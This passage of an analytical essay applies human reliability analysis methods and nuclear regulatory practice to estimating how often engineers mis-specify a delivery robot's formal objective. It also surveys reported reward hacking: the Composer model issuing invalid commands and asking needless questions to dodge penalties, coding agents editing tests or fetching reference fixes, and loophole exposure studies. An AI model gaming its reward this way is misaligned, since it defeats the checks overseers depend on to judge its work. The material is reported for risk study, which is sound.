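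Before composing anything, she needs propositions, and somebody has to decide whether a door that is slightly ajar counts as *closed*. Suppose the operator has now remembered the people in the corridors. The engineer adds G(person → brake), where *person* is true when a sensor detects somebody within 1 metre. The robot travels at 1.5 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, so its stopping distance is:

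1.5² ÷ (2 × 1) = 1.125 metres

The robot can satisfy this formula and still hit somebody who is standing still. The Handbook gives human error probabilities for misreading a value, but the person writing this formula had no value to read.

### When nobody has settled the right answer

The Halden researchers set their success criteria beforehand, but the robot's operator may not yet have a view on what should happen if the battery runs low halfway through a delivery. The operator may form one only after finding the robot in a corridor with a drained battery and a parcel on board.

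Suppose 100 engineers write the formula on Monday and ten get it wrong. On Thursday the operator finds the stranded robot and decides that it should recharge during a delivery if its battery falls below 10 percent. All 100 formulas are now wrong, so the HEP has risen from 0.10 to 1, although the formulas haven't changed. The analyst can judge the formulas by what the operator wanted on Monday, which keeps the HEP at 0.10 but ignores the error that stranded the robot. Alternatively, the analyst can call the missing battery rule a requirement error and estimate separately how often operators discover that they wanted something else. None of the methods tried on the robot provides a value for that. Values for diagnosing a plant fault are a poor substitute, because a crew may misjudge which steam generator is leaking, but their beliefs don't affect which one it is.

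Some requirements go unstated because everyone takes them for granted. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards from learning environments whose designers left constraints implicit. This resembles the distinction between translation and requirement errors, and the boundary is also unclear, because the reward and the constraints together specify the task.

A human courier knows most of the implicit constraints without being told, such as not blocking the lift all afternoon. If an analyst tries to count the constraints that a formula omits, the omission rate depends on how many the analyst lists. For the same formula, one consultant might list 20 hazards and find 5 missing, a rate of 25 percent, while another might list 200 and find 170 missing, a rate of 85 percent.

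### Several days and several versions

No deadline in the simulator studies was longer than three hours, but the engineer may work on the formula for a week, and each training run may give her a reason to change it.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Let *e* be the chance that the current version is wrong, *r* the chance that a revision corrects a wrong version, and *p* the chance that it spoils a right one. After one revision:

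new *e* = *e* × (1 − *r*) + (1 − *e*) × *p*

With the invented values *r* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.05, an analyst who starts from THERP's 1.2 percent gets an error probability of 5.5 percent after one revision and 8.9 percent after five. Starting from 28 percent, the rate that Greenman and colleagues measured for researchers, the probability falls to 17.6 percent and then 9.4 percent over the same revisions. Both sequences approach *p* ÷ (*p* + *r*), or 9.1 percent.

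After a few revisions, the analyst's original estimate hardly matters. The answer depends on *p* and *r*, and nobody seems to have measured either for temporal formulas. Revision doesn't reliably improve an objective, since many of Booth's participants discarded a better reward function than the one they submitted.

### Why training can find the flaw

A good estimate of the error probability would still leave out what happens next. For a single error:

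P(harm) = P(error) × P(activation given error) × P(harm given activation)

Activation means that the error changes what the system does. In a plant, this usually takes a separate event. If a technician leaves a valve closed after maintenance, the error may matter only when a pipe breaks and the crew needs the water. The closed valve doesn't cause the break, so an analyst can estimate the frequency of pipe breaks separately and multiply it by the probability of the error.

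A robot with a fixed route would be similar. If the engineer writes F for G in the lab clause, the error matters only if the route happens to lead through the lab while the door is closed. But suppose a learning program trains the robot and gives it one point for every fast delivery in a run that satisfies the formula. If the robot can push the door open and the lab is a shortcut, runs through the closed lab score higher, and training makes them more common. Activation then depends on the error itself, because a correct formula would have given those runs no points.

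The table shows the effect with invented probabilities for activation and harm. The last two rows use other values for P(error). One is THERP's estimate after a review with low dependence, which removes about nine errors in ten. The other is the roughly 20 percent from the more careful HEART and CREAM codings.

| Case | P(error) | P(activation given error) | P(harm given activation) | P(harm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
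| Fixed route | 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.000012 |
| Trained robot | 0.012 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0006 |
| Trained robot, reviewed formula | 0.0012 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.00006 |
| Trained robot, higher error estimate | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Training makes harm 50 times as likely here, and the review reduces that likelihood only tenfold. An analyst who reused the 0.01 from the fixed route would therefore underestimate the risk even if the HEP were exactly right.

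However, the middle term needs a time period. If a fixed route has a 1 percent chance each day of leading through the closed lab, the chance over a year is 1 − 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 97 percent. A fault that nobody finds will probably matter eventually in either robot, but training can try thousands of runs in a short time and then repeats whatever scored well.

The middle term also depends on which error the engineer made. If she writes G ¬lab, which keeps the robot out of the lab even when the door is open, the formula is too strict. It offers no shortcut, and somebody in the lab will complain about missing parcels. If the formula is too lax, the robot can learn to exploit it during training, and there may be no complaints. A single HEP for choosing a wrong symbol therefore combines errors with very different chances of activation.

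### What developers have reported

Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, trains its Composer model partly on the reactions of real users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two flaws in the reward. One involved the commands Composer often has to issue to other programs, for example to read a file. The developers originally discarded every example with an invalid command, so those examples could never bring a penalty. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. The developers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

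The other flaw was that a bad edit to the user's code could lower the reward but a clarifying question could not, so Composer learned to ask questions in place of risky edits. Jackson and colleagues noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward. Composer's invalid commands and needless questions turned up where they avoided a penalty, whereas in a program that didn't learn they would presumably have turned up more or less at random.

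OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a flaw that spread beyond the setting where it arose. To train an optional "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, OpenAI rewarded a playful style. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The personality accounted for only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins. During training, however, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the personality. By the time OpenAI found the cause, its next model was already in training and had the same tendency.

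The goblins did no real harm, so the last term in the equation was close to zero. But the case has no good parallel among maintenance errors, because closing one valve by mistake doesn't cause the same error in other pipes.

Reports like these can't supply a value for the middle term, since developers seldom write about flaws that never appeared in training. *LEGO-RL* (2026) gives some rates for a system that trains coding agents to fix software faults. Before the developers added safeguards, some agents looked in the project's stored history (4.6 to 20.5 percent), edited the test files (2.4 to 19.4 percent) or downloaded the reference fix (1.9 percent). These are plausible examples of missing requirements that nobody noticed until an agent violated them. In a further 2.5 percent, the grading program applied the reference fix itself, so the reward no longer depended on what the agent had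 done.

The rate also depends on the model. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that all the leading models it tested exploited flawed specifications, with Grok 4 doing so most often and Claude models least often. It also found that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increased the rate. If a company replaces the robot's model with a newer one, the old estimate of the middle term may no longer apply, even if the formula stays the same.

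### Which flaws does training find?

Training doesn't find every flaw. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with another language model as the judge of its answers. Some judges accepted worthless answers, such as a single opening bracket. The researchers calculated an exposure for each kind of worthless answer:

exposure = answers per training step × share of answers of this kind × chance that the judge accepts one

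Each training step had 256 answers. If 2 percent of them are of one kind and the judge accepts 60 percent of those, the exposure is about 3.1. If 0.5 percent are of a second kind and the judge accepts 90 percent of those, the exposure is about 1.2. Training will probably exploit the first kind sooner, even though the judge accepts a larger share of the second.

In all 12 of the main runs in which training exploited a flaw, the flaw with the highest exposure took over first. The flaw that the judge accepted most often took over first in only six. The judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether training would exploit it. Of two related judges, training exploited the more accurate one in all three runs on hard problems and the less accurate one in only one of three.

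Difficulty also mattered. All 12 cases came from 21 runs on hard problems, and none came from easy ones. The training method compares each answer with seven others to the same problem. An answer scores about 2.5 standard deviations above the group's average if it is the only one of the eight that the judge accepts, but only about 0.5 above if the judge accepts six. A trick that the judge accepts therefore gains most on problems where honest attempts usually fail. By the same reasoning, the robot would be most likely to learn the short cut through the lab if the permitted route rarely delivers a parcel on time.

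These results don't mean that training generally exploits 12 flaws in 21, because Lyu and colleagues first trained the model to produce some of the worthless answers. The model hardly ever produced them on its own (19 times in 174,760), and three comparison runs without this preparation showed no exploitation. The experiment suggests that an analyst can predict which flaw will matter from measurements of the model and the judge. None of those measurements concerns the person who wrote the judge's instructions, so HRA would not supply them.

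### Can HRA be extended to this work?

Defenders of HRA can reply that it has long dealt with hidden errors. Analysts routinely estimate the chance that maintenance staff leave equipment disabled and combine it with the chance that an accident occurs before anyone notices. On this view, the delay between writing the robot's formula and entering the closed lab is a familiar kind of problem for HRA.

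Activation is not always independent of human error in a plant either. In 1995, Barriere, Wreathall and colleagues described accidents in which people started the event or made it worse by turning off safety systems (*Multidisciplinary Framework for Human Reliability Analysis*). Some errors also created new plant conditions that led to further errors. But they described these accidents to show what HRA was missing. The methods of the time dealt mainly with omissions and, according to Barriere and colleagues, were not designed to account for errors of commission or for linked actions at different stages of an accident.

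IDHEAS-G, the general framework behind IDHEAS-ECA, gives the defenders a better argument. The NRC developed both because analysts had begun to use HRA in situations that earlier methods did not cover. IDHEAS-G uses the same general mental functions as IDHEAS-ECA and lists 20 factors that affect them. Xing and colleagues drew these factors from research and from experience in fields including aviation and chemical processing. They also designed the framework to take in error data from other fields, which they thought might be its major contribution.

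This reply shows that an analyst could in principle apply HRA to formal objectives. Understanding and deciding reasonably describe what the engineer does with "until", and an error rate from a logic experiment could go into the same framework as one from a simulator. Factors such as task complexity and the reliability of information apply to her work, though others, such as resistance to physical movement, don't.

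It doesn't establish that the resulting HEPs would be right. Xing and colleagues say that further research is needed on validating the model that produces the HEPs and on errors of commission. Writing F instead of G is an error of commission. By 2022 the NRC had finished the general method and drafted its data report, but the status of the part on error recovery was still "to be determined". An analyst would also need data on how often people leave out requirements or introduce mistakes into a correct formula while revising it, which control-room data will not provide.

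Even a complete set of HEPs would cover only the first term of the equation. Estimating the middle term means studying the trained system. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried something close to this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with earlier models, had the new model write the next reply, and used the results to forecast how often it would misbehave after release. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates, a tighter margin than the factor of ten in Kirwan's test of HRA. But for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 35.2. They attributed most of the larger errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. Their approach also requires a trained model, so an engineer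 could not use it to decide whether a formula is safe to train on.

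## What would make an error estimate defensible?

An analyst can follow a published method correctly and put the chance of an error in the robot's formula at either 1 percent or 50 percent, so following a method is not enough to justify the result. Nuclear regulators have the same difficulty with risk assessments from plant owners, and have set out what they expect of a human reliability analysis (HRA) before they rely on it.

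### What nuclear regulators expect

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (2005) lists 38 practices that apply whichever method the analyst uses. The analyst has to define each failure as a specific event, justify the data, state the uncertainty of the human error probabilities that matter, and check that the results are reasonable. The records must include judgements as well as calculations, so that a knowledgeable reviewer can reproduce the analysis at least approximately. The NRC does not expect every analysis to meet every practice, only to be as realistic as the decision requires.

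A year later, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* (2006) compared ten methods and guides with this list. Most were mainly tools for calculating HEPs. The NRC argued that the rest of the process matters at least as much, because a risk model that leaves out an important action can be badly wrong even if every HEP in it is accurate. It also told analysts to stop reshaping a problem to suit a method they had already chosen.

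The engineering institute IEEE publishes a shorter, non-binding guide to the whole process, whose aims include reproducible conclusions and standardised documentation (IEEE, 2017). *Overview of the 2017 Revision to IEEE Standard 1082* (Boring, 2018) describes the guide's eight steps, from choosing a team to reviewing the results. The revision added dependence and errors of commission, which the 1997 edition did not mention. One of the 16 experts consulted thought that newer guidance had made the guide obsolete. The others wanted to keep it, partly for industries such as oil and gas that may lack the nuclear industry's risk models. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2015) instead evaluated HRA methods against a list of desirable attributes, to help regulators and operators judge which are appropriate.

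None of this guidance makes an HEP accurate. Two teams could document everything and still disagree by a factor of 40, but a reviewer could use the documentation to find the choice that caused the difference.

### Applying the requirements to a formula

A defensible estimate needs a more precise definition of failure than "the engineer writes the wrong formula." A better definition is that the formula she submits, before anyone else reads it, allows a run that the operator's written requirement forbids, or forbids one that the requirement allows. This definition specifies the unit and stage of work being assessed, excludes errors in the requirement itself, and requires the operator to settle what the requirement means before anyone counts errors.

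Risk analysts used to give an HRA specialist a list of events and get back a list of probabilities. The NRC no longer considers this good practice. It wants a team that includes people who know the work, and it recommends watching the task and discussing it with those who do it. For the robot, the analyst could watch the engineer write a few formulas and ask what she thinks "until" means. An afternoon of this might settle whether the missing procedure matters. The choice of how to treat that procedure changed the SPAR-H estimate from 1.1 to 53 percent.

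If watching her doesn't settle a choice, the analyst should report the result of each option. The NRC suggests rerunning an analysis with extreme values of the HEPs. If the company would accept the formula at HEART's 2 percent but reject it at 44 percent, the analyst should say that the company can't use HEART to decide whether to accept it.

Justifying the data is the hardest requirement to meet. According to the NRC's evaluation, the data behind THERP are largely from the 1960s. An analyst who uses THERP's 0.003 as the error probability for a formula has to argue that writing logic resembles the work those data came from, and the experiments on temporal logic are evidence against that resemblance.

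Analysts often begin with deliberately high placeholder probabilities to find out which errors deserve a closer look. The NRC sets minimum placeholders of 0.01 for errors made before an accident starts, such as leaving a valve closed after maintenance, and 0.1 for errors in responding to the accident. A faulty formula is more like a pre-accident error, but even 0.1 would be too low for it. A placeholder has to be clearly higher than the real error rate, and the researchers in Greenman's study got 28 percent of their formulas wrong.

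The NRC is also wary of very low estimates. For several errors that occur together during the response to an accident, it wants the combined probability to stay above roughly 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 unless the analyst can justify a lower value. The BAHAMAS equations give a probability below 1 in a million that a formula is still faulty after two reviews, which would need a strong justification in a nuclear plant.

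### Asking experts

If no suitable data exist, an analyst can ask experts to estimate the human error probability (HEP). *Procedures for Using Expert Judgment to Estimate Human Error Probabilities* (Seaver and Stillwell, 1983) sets out when this is reasonable. Seaver and Stillwell thought well-controlled experiments were clearly better, but experiments in working plants would have been slow and very expensive, if possible at all, and regulators needed estimates quickly after Three Mile Island.

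That argument is much weaker for formulas, because an experiment on writing them needs no reactor. Participants can write a short formula in minutes, and a program can check whether two formulas mean the same thing.

The evidence on experts was mixed. Weather forecasters were very well calibrated, so when they gave a 30 percent chance of rain, it rained about 30 percent of the time. Doctors and nurses also did well, but tended to overestimate the chance of severe outcomes. Bankers and stock analysts did no better than random guessing, perhaps because their information was of little use for prediction. Seaver and Stillwell also warned that people judge very small probabilities poorly and even forecasters lose their accuracy outside their own subject.

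Engineers with long experience of writing formulas may not be good judges of how often people get them wrong. Unlike weather forecasters, who learn the next day whether it rained, they may never find out which of their old formulas were wrong. Teachers who mark logic exercises get better feedback, but it is about students' errors. An analyst could test engineers and teachers by asking them to predict error rates that researchers have already measured, and then rely only on those who come close.

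Experts also disagree with one another. Eurocontrol, the European air-traffic organisation, asked pilots, controllers and ground staff to estimate the chances of several errors in landing an aircraft. For each of six sampled errors, the highest estimate was between 10 and 55 times the lowest. The group struggled to agree, so the organisers took the geometric mean, which for *n* estimates is the *n*th root of their product. Estimates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 have a geometric mean of 0.01, but a reader who saw only that figure would not know that the highest estimate was 100 times the lowest.

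### The Success Likelihood Index Method and its anchors

Experts may find it easier to compare tasks than to estimate a probability. David Embrey and his colleagues built the Success Likelihood Index Method (SLIM) on this idea in 1984. A year earlier, Seaver and Stillwell had declined to recommend a procedure of this kind until more research had been done on it.

The experts choose the performance shaping factors that matter, give each one a weight, and rate every task on each factor. A task's index is the sum of weight × rating. The analyst then converts the index into an HEP:

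log HEP = *a* × index + *b*

The equation has two unknowns, *a* and *b*, so the analyst needs at least two "anchor" tasks with known error rates.

Studies have measured error rates for writing temporal logic, so an analyst could try this for the robot. The ratings below are invented and run from 1 (worst) to 9 (best). The weights are 0.5 for familiarity, 0.3 for clarity of the requirement and 0.2 for time. The anchors are the researchers in Greenman's first study and the later students who had one lecture.

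| Task | Familiarity | Clarity | Time | Index | HEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor: researchers | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.28 (measured) |
| Anchor: students after one lecture | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3.0 | 0.63 (measured) |
| "Until" clause | 3 | 5 | 9 | 4.8 | 0.24 |
| Lab clause | 9 | 8 | 9 | 8.7 | 0.03 |

With logarithms to base 10, the anchors give *a* ≈ −0.235 and *b* ≈ 0.504. If the experts rate the students' familiarity at 2 instead of 1, the estimate for the "until" clause falls only from 24 to 22 percent. The estimate for the lab clause falls from 2.9 to 0.9 percent, even though its ratings are unchanged.

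The estimate for the lab clause is so sensitive because the clause's index lies far beyond both anchors. An analyst could fix this with a third anchor, an easy specification task with a known error rate of around 1 percent, but nobody seems to have published one. Melchers measured error rates of 1 to 2 percent for steps in structural design, which differs from writing specifications. SLIM can therefore give rough estimates for hard clauses, but its estimates for easy clauses, which are probably more common, have little support.

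The NRC's evaluation also found that adding up the ratings can hide a serious problem. Suppose the engineer knows the pattern perfectly and has plenty of time, but the operator's sentence is extremely ambiguous. With ratings of 9, 1 and 9, the index is 6.6 and the HEP is only 9 percent, even though neither time nor familiarity would tell her which meaning the operator had in mind.

### When the data contradict the table

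An analyst who has a table value and a few observations can combine them with a Bayesian update, the same kind of calculation that the Halden researchers used. Suppose the analyst starts from THERP's standard HEP, a median of 0.003 with an error factor of 5. This is a lognormal distribution with bounds of 0.0006 and 0.015. Then 30 engineers each write one comparable clause, and nine get it wrong. For each possible HEP, *p*, the updated probability is proportional to:

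prior probability of *p* × *p*⁹ × (1 − *p*)²¹

On a logarithmic scale, the result peaks at about 0.18, with bounds of about 0.08 and 0.30. The analyst could report this as a compromise between the Handbook and the experiment.

The updated estimate would be a poor compromise between the prior and the data. The observed error rate was 0.30, a hundred times the prior's median. Even if the true human error probability were at the prior's upper bound of 0.015, the chance of nine or more errors in 30 would be about 4 in 10 billion. Averaged over the whole prior, the chance is still less than 1 in 100,000. The 0.003 figure probably describes some other task. The update doesn't reveal this, because it produces an estimate however badly the prior and the data disagree.

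Keeping the discredited prior distorts the estimate (the peak of the posterior), pulling it from 0.30 down to 0.18. With ten times as many trials and the same error rate, the estimate would be 0.29, so enough data would outweigh the prior. With only 30 trials, the analyst should start from a prior that reflects how little anyone knows about the task. Widening the prior by raising its error factor to 30, the value BAHAMAS uses for diagnosis, moves the estimate to 0.27.

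### The cost of claiming a low error rate

Suppose a company wants to claim that its engineers' HEP is below 0.01. If the HEP were exactly 0.01, the chance of *n* correct formulas in a row would be 0.99ⁿ. To make the claim with 95 percent confidence, the company needs this chance to be no more than 5 percent:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

It therefore needs 299 trials without an error. If one engineer slips, the company needs 473 trials with no second error. Lower claims cost proportionally more:

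| Claim | Trials needed without an error |
|---|---|
| HEP below 0.1 | 29 |
| HEP below 0.01 | 299 |
| HEP below 0.003 | 998 |
| HEP below 0.001 | 2,995 |

Good engineers can easily fail such a test. If their true HEP is 0.003, well below the claimed limit, they have only a 41 percent chance of writing 299 correct formulas in a row.

The trials also have to be independent. Thirty engineers who write ten formulas each produce 300 formulas, but an engineer who misunderstands "until" will probably get several of their ten wrong. If *m* is the number of formulas per person and *r* is the correlation between one person's results, statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*. With an invented *r* of 0.3, the 300 formulas are equivalent to about 81 independent trials, which is enough to support a claimed error rate of 0.04 but not 0.01.

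### A study that could be done

A company or university could measure the HEP for ordinary specification work with about 60 people who write objectives as part of their job. The requirements should be a random sample from real projects, unlike Greenman's questions, which were chosen for the misunderstandings they revealed. It would be better to draw each participant's five requirements from a pool of 100 than to give everyone the same five, because the study would then measure errors on only those five.

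Before the study starts, the operator who issued each requirement settles what it means. Two logicians then write reference formulas separately, and the operator resolves any differences. The engineers in the study don't see these formulas, but they can ask the operator questions and use their normal tools, as they would at work. The researchers save every draft to see how many errors the engineers catch by themselves, which the 2022 experiment could not measure.

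A program compares the meaning of each final formula with that of its reference. The researchers classify the errors as omissions or commissions, and as too strict or too lax, since training can exploit a lax formula. A short interview afterwards can help separate slips from mistakes.

Requirement errors need a separate exercise. The operator and a safety specialist first agree on a list of, say, 12 things the robot must do or avoid, and keep it from the engineer. She gets only a brief description and can ask questions. The researchers then count how many of the 12 her formula omits, which gives an omission rate for that list only.

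Review needs its own measurement because reviewers tend to share the author's misunderstandings. The reviewers should see a mixture of correct formulas, formulas with errors that the participants really made, and formulas with random slips that the researchers planted. The planted slips give an estimate of N, the chance of missing an unrelated error. If M is the share of real errors that the reviewers miss, THERP's equation can be turned round to give the degree of dependence:

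*a* = (M − N) ÷ (1 − N)

If, for example, M were 55 percent and N were 10 percent, *a* would be 0.5, which THERP calls high dependence. The researchers would need many real errors to estimate this precisely. If reviewers missed 20 of 40 errors, the plausible range for M would be about 34 to 66 percent.

At 20 minutes per formula, the main study would take about 100 hours of the participants' time. If the true error rate were 20 percent, the study would probably measure it to within about 7 percentage points, after allowing for some similarity between formulas by the same person or for the same requirement. It could not support a claimed error rate of 0.001, but it would supply the easy anchor tasks that SLIM lacks if some of the requirements turned out to be easy.

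### Comparing practices or claiming a number

Until someone runs such a study, an analyst could use HRA only to compare working practices. The NRC wants HEPs to be reasonable "first and foremost, relative to each other" and only then in absolute terms. If THERP's values were all twenty times too low, the ratio between two practices would still be right. A company could use HRA to choose between free composition and a library of standard patterns without knowing how often either fails.

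However, THERP's values are unlikely to all be wrong by the same factor. They may be nearly right for slips in familiar clauses, which a library would reduce. They seem to be far too low for cases where an engineer picks the wrong pattern because she misunderstands "until", and a library would do little to prevent those. An analyst who used THERP alone would therefore overstate the benefit of the library.

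When errors are common, measuring a difference between practices also takes less data than supporting a low human error probability (HEP). To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 28 to 14 percent, researchers need about 130 independent formulas from each group. Detecting a fall from 1 to 0.5 percent would take about 4,700 from each.

The argument for absolute numbers is that a company can't decide how much to spend from a comparison alone. Suppose a review costs $200 and catches half of all errors, and a wrong formula costs $10,000 to fix later. If the HEP is THERP's 0.006, the review saves an average of $30 per formula and isn't worth its price. If the HEP is 0.28, it saves $1,400. The review is equally effective in both cases, so the company needs the absolute HEP to decide whether to pay for it. IEC 61508 can't help with this decision because it gives specification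 faults no probability.

A rough estimate is often good enough. The review in this example breaks even at an HEP of 0.04, so the company only has to know whether its engineers' error rate is above or below 4 percent. Nine errors in 30 trials would show that it is above, because the lower bound is 8 percent even though the borrowed prior lowers the estimate.
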